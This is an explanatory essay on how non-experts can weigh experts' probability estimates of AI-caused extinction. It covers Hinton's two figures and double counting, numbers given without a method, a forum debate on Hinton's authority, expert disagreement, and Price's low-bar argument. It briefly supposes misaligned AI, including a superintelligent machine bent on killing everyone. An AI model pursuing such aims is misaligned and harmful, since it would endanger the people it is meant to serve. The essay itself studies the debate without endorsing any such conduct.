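Specialists in AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, are much more worried. *Experts are highly concerned*, a page from the website AISafety.info, cites a survey in which alignment researchers and others who specialise in existential risk from AI gave a median probability of 30 percent for an existential disaster from misaligned AI. They have thought about the problem more than most, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent in 2022 was far lower. The two groups were made up of different kinds of people and answered different questions, and a reader who chooses to trust one group over the other has already made much of the decision about how far to change their belief.

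### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows. *Experts are highly concerned* quotes him saying, in a 2024 question-and-answer session at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that he himself thinks the existential risk is "more than 50%". He doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower.

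Hinton was right to lower his estimate of the risk. If well-informed colleagues look at the same evidence and are less worried, he may have made a mistake, and it would be arrogant to ignore that possibility. But his audience often hears only his original estimate or only the lowered one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20 percent without mentioning that he had lowered it. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives only the higher figure, which it describes as his independent personal assessment.

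A reader relying on Hinton alone should use his figure of 10 to 20 percent, because it includes what he has learned from other people. To combine his judgement with LeCun's, the reader should use Hinton's higher figure, because the lower one already allows for people who think as LeCun does.

Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton's own estimate is 50 percent and LeCun's is 1 percent. If Hinton averages the two, he announces 25.5 percent. A reader who then averages that figure with LeCun's 1 percent gets about 13 percent. She meant to weight the two men equally, but she has given LeCun's estimate three quarters of the weight.

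Double counting can also make the risk look too high. Hinton knows Bengio, so his range already allows for Bengio's concern, and anyone who treats Bengio's 20 percent as separate confirmation counts Bengio twice. The problem grows if other researchers defer to Hinton. Suppose a colleague who would have said 2 percent moves to 10 percent because of Hinton's estimate. Hinton may then become more confident when he hears that his colleague agrees, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

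Scientists could avoid much of this by giving two numbers, one for their own reading of the evidence and one for what they believe after hearing other people's views. Hinton gave both at METR. Most interviewers ask for only one number and usually get the one that includes other people's views.

### Numbers without a method

Hinton hasn't shown how he calculated either figure. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains about experts who announce conclusions that nobody else can investigate. One example is McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. McKinsey based it on a proprietary database and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts. Another is Christiano's remark that there might be a 50/50 chance of catastrophe shortly after AI reaches human level.

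Boyd accepts that people often have to trust experts without examining their evidence. But he objects to bare numbers, because non-experts recognise expertise partly by how well someone explains a belief and responds to criticism. Bare numbers also make it harder to spot people speaking outside their expertise. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, said he had warned everyone about AI in 1984. If Cameron and Christiano both offered only a percentage, a listener would have little besides their reputations to tell them apart.

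The complaint is fairer about the numbers than about the people. Hinton and Christiano have both explained at length why they are worried, but they haven't explained why those reasons lead to 10 percent or 50 percent rather than 3 percent, and they probably can't. Hinton described his range as more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Yet in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he says it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk is as low as 1 percent, without explaining how he can rule that out when nobody knows how to make the estimate.

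Sceptics' numbers are no better. Ng had no more past cases to count than Hinton did, although his one in 10 million looks more precise than Hinton's range. Huang's claim that there is no chance AI will destroy the world by 2030 is weaker still, because the short period makes a low figure reasonable but nobody can justify zero. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's reply that Huang is too confident about something nobody can calculate.

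The public may also understand these numbers differently from how researchers mean them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios explained that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but to the public it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the company's next generation of aircraft has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

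A listener who takes 10 percent as a measurement will therefore move her belief too far. But she would also be wrong to ignore it, since she has still learned that the scientist can't rule out the risk and doesn't think it's remote.

### Why care what Hinton thinks?

Just after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, someone posted *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* on an internet forum popular with people who study AI risk. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The poster asked whether members thought Hinton had private information or good arguments, or just found him useful for persuading others. The poster's own beliefs had changed very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and the poster guessed that people cited Hinton mainly to reach the public and the powerful.

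Most replies agreed. One said Hinton's worry was better evidence that concern about AI isn't silly than that it is correct. Because Hinton shares the concern, it is hard to dismiss it as coming only from people who know nothing about AI or want to sell it. Another called him the ultimate appeal to authority and admitted that this wasn't a very rational argument, but said that dismissing an idea because of its low status was even less rational.

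A few people thought Hinton's opinion was evidence about the danger itself. One suggested that he might have seen unreleased models at Google. That was reasonable in 2023, but his inside knowledge gets older every year, and in 2026 he was alarmed by what he heard at Christiano's lecture. The same person thought Hinton's background in cognitive science might help explain why he and LeCun see the problem differently, but was unsure.

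The forum's members had less to learn from Hinton than most people do. Someone who has studied the arguments for the extinction claim has already taken them into account, so she learns from Hinton's endorsement only that another clever person finds them convincing, while someone who has never heard them learns that there are some worth hearing. His endorsement should therefore move a newcomer's belief more than a specialist's, and the newcomer should give it less weight as she learns the reasons behind it.

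Hinton seems to see his role similarly. In one reply, someone recalled him telling METR that he didn't plan to do safety research, and that he gave interviews because he could help most that way and liked seeing himself on television.

### Is the disagreement itself alarming?

The website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book If Anyone Builds It argues that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree about the machines they build as much as the pioneers of deep learning disagree about superintelligence. By comparison, it says, roughly all the Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war presented a substantial risk of catastrophe.

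Immaturity usually makes a field safer. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because they had to understand a bomb in detail before they could make one. But AI companies can produce more capable systems without understanding how those systems work inside, since training sets the weights. The website compares this to physicists who could grow bigger and bigger bombs while arguing about what made them explode.

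Even according to the website, disagreement doesn't prove its case, and readers should evaluate the arguments for themselves. Its best point is the comparison with growing bombs, because researchers on both sides accept that they can't fully explain what large networks do. Without that understanding, they have less right to promise that the networks are safe.

The Manhattan Project comparison is much weaker, because it compares different questions. The physicists would have been judging how bad a thermonuclear war would be if it happened. LeCun would presumably agree that a superintelligent machine bent on killing everyone would be a catastrophe, but he denies that anyone will build one and let it loose. Physicists with a mature understanding of the hydrogen bomb could likewise disagree about whether governments would ever use it.

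We would expect experts to disagree about a new technology whether or not it was dangerous, so their disagreement is weak evidence for the extinction claim, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It counts more heavily against anyone who claims to be certain, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The website also includes a hypothetical in which "two-thirds of the most-decorated scientists" warn about the bombs. That share comes from the three Turing Award winners, so the argument depends on the same small panel as the worked example. LeCun and Ng have given several counterarguments, even if some are weak, although according to the website the other side dismisses concerns without much counterargument.

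### Price's low bar

A non-expert may not need to decide who is right to judge whether the danger deserves attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He is a philosopher who used to direct the academic work of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly neutral, but his principle is common in safety work.

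His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals on its rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected angrily to a delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while NASA's engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

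Price wants the standard for a danger to the whole species to be at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing concern about extinction as "fearmongering" in a 2023 editorial, when some of the field's leading scientists had expressed it. *Nature* had no comparable body of expertise showing that they were wrong.

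Price accepts that both sides include major figures, but he thinks they carry different burdens of proof. A criminal court requires much more of the prosecution than of the defence, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room, by contrast, acts on weak evidence of a heart attack and examines many healthy people so as not to miss a sick one. If wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could kill eight billion people, LeCun and Ng need a very strong case before everyone else can stop paying attention, while Hinton and Bengio only have to show that the danger is credible.

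By coincidence, Ng's estimate of extinction risk is also one in 10 million, though over a century instead of per flight. Even a reader who trusts Ng has to allow that he may be wrong. Suppose she is 95 percent sure that his figure is right and gives a 5 percent chance to Hinton's 10 percent. If we ignore the different periods they had in mind, her overall estimate is 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5 percent, which is 50,000 times Ng's figure and far above Price's bar.

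Price considers two objections. The first is that engineers can estimate the risk of a faulty seal from evidence, while nobody can do this for AI. He replies that the difference is one of degree, because NASA had no large trials to rely on either, and people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always matter, you should give your wallet to a stranger who says he will destroy the world unless you do. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

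That answer depends on the numbers Boyd complains about. If Hinton's 10 percent is a gut feeling, it can't show by itself that the probability is well above that of a mugger's threat. Price also needs the scientists' reasons, and it helps him that they have published them.

His principle also covers only when a risk deserves attention, which takes fairly little to give. An emergency doctor examines every patient with chest pain but operates on only some of them. A small credible chance of extinction is enough to justify paying researchers to study it and asking companies to report dangerous incidents. A long halt to training large models would do much more harm, possibly including delaying medical advances until they were too late for some patients, so anyone who asks for one needs more support than a small credible chance of extinction and a famous scientist's endorsement.
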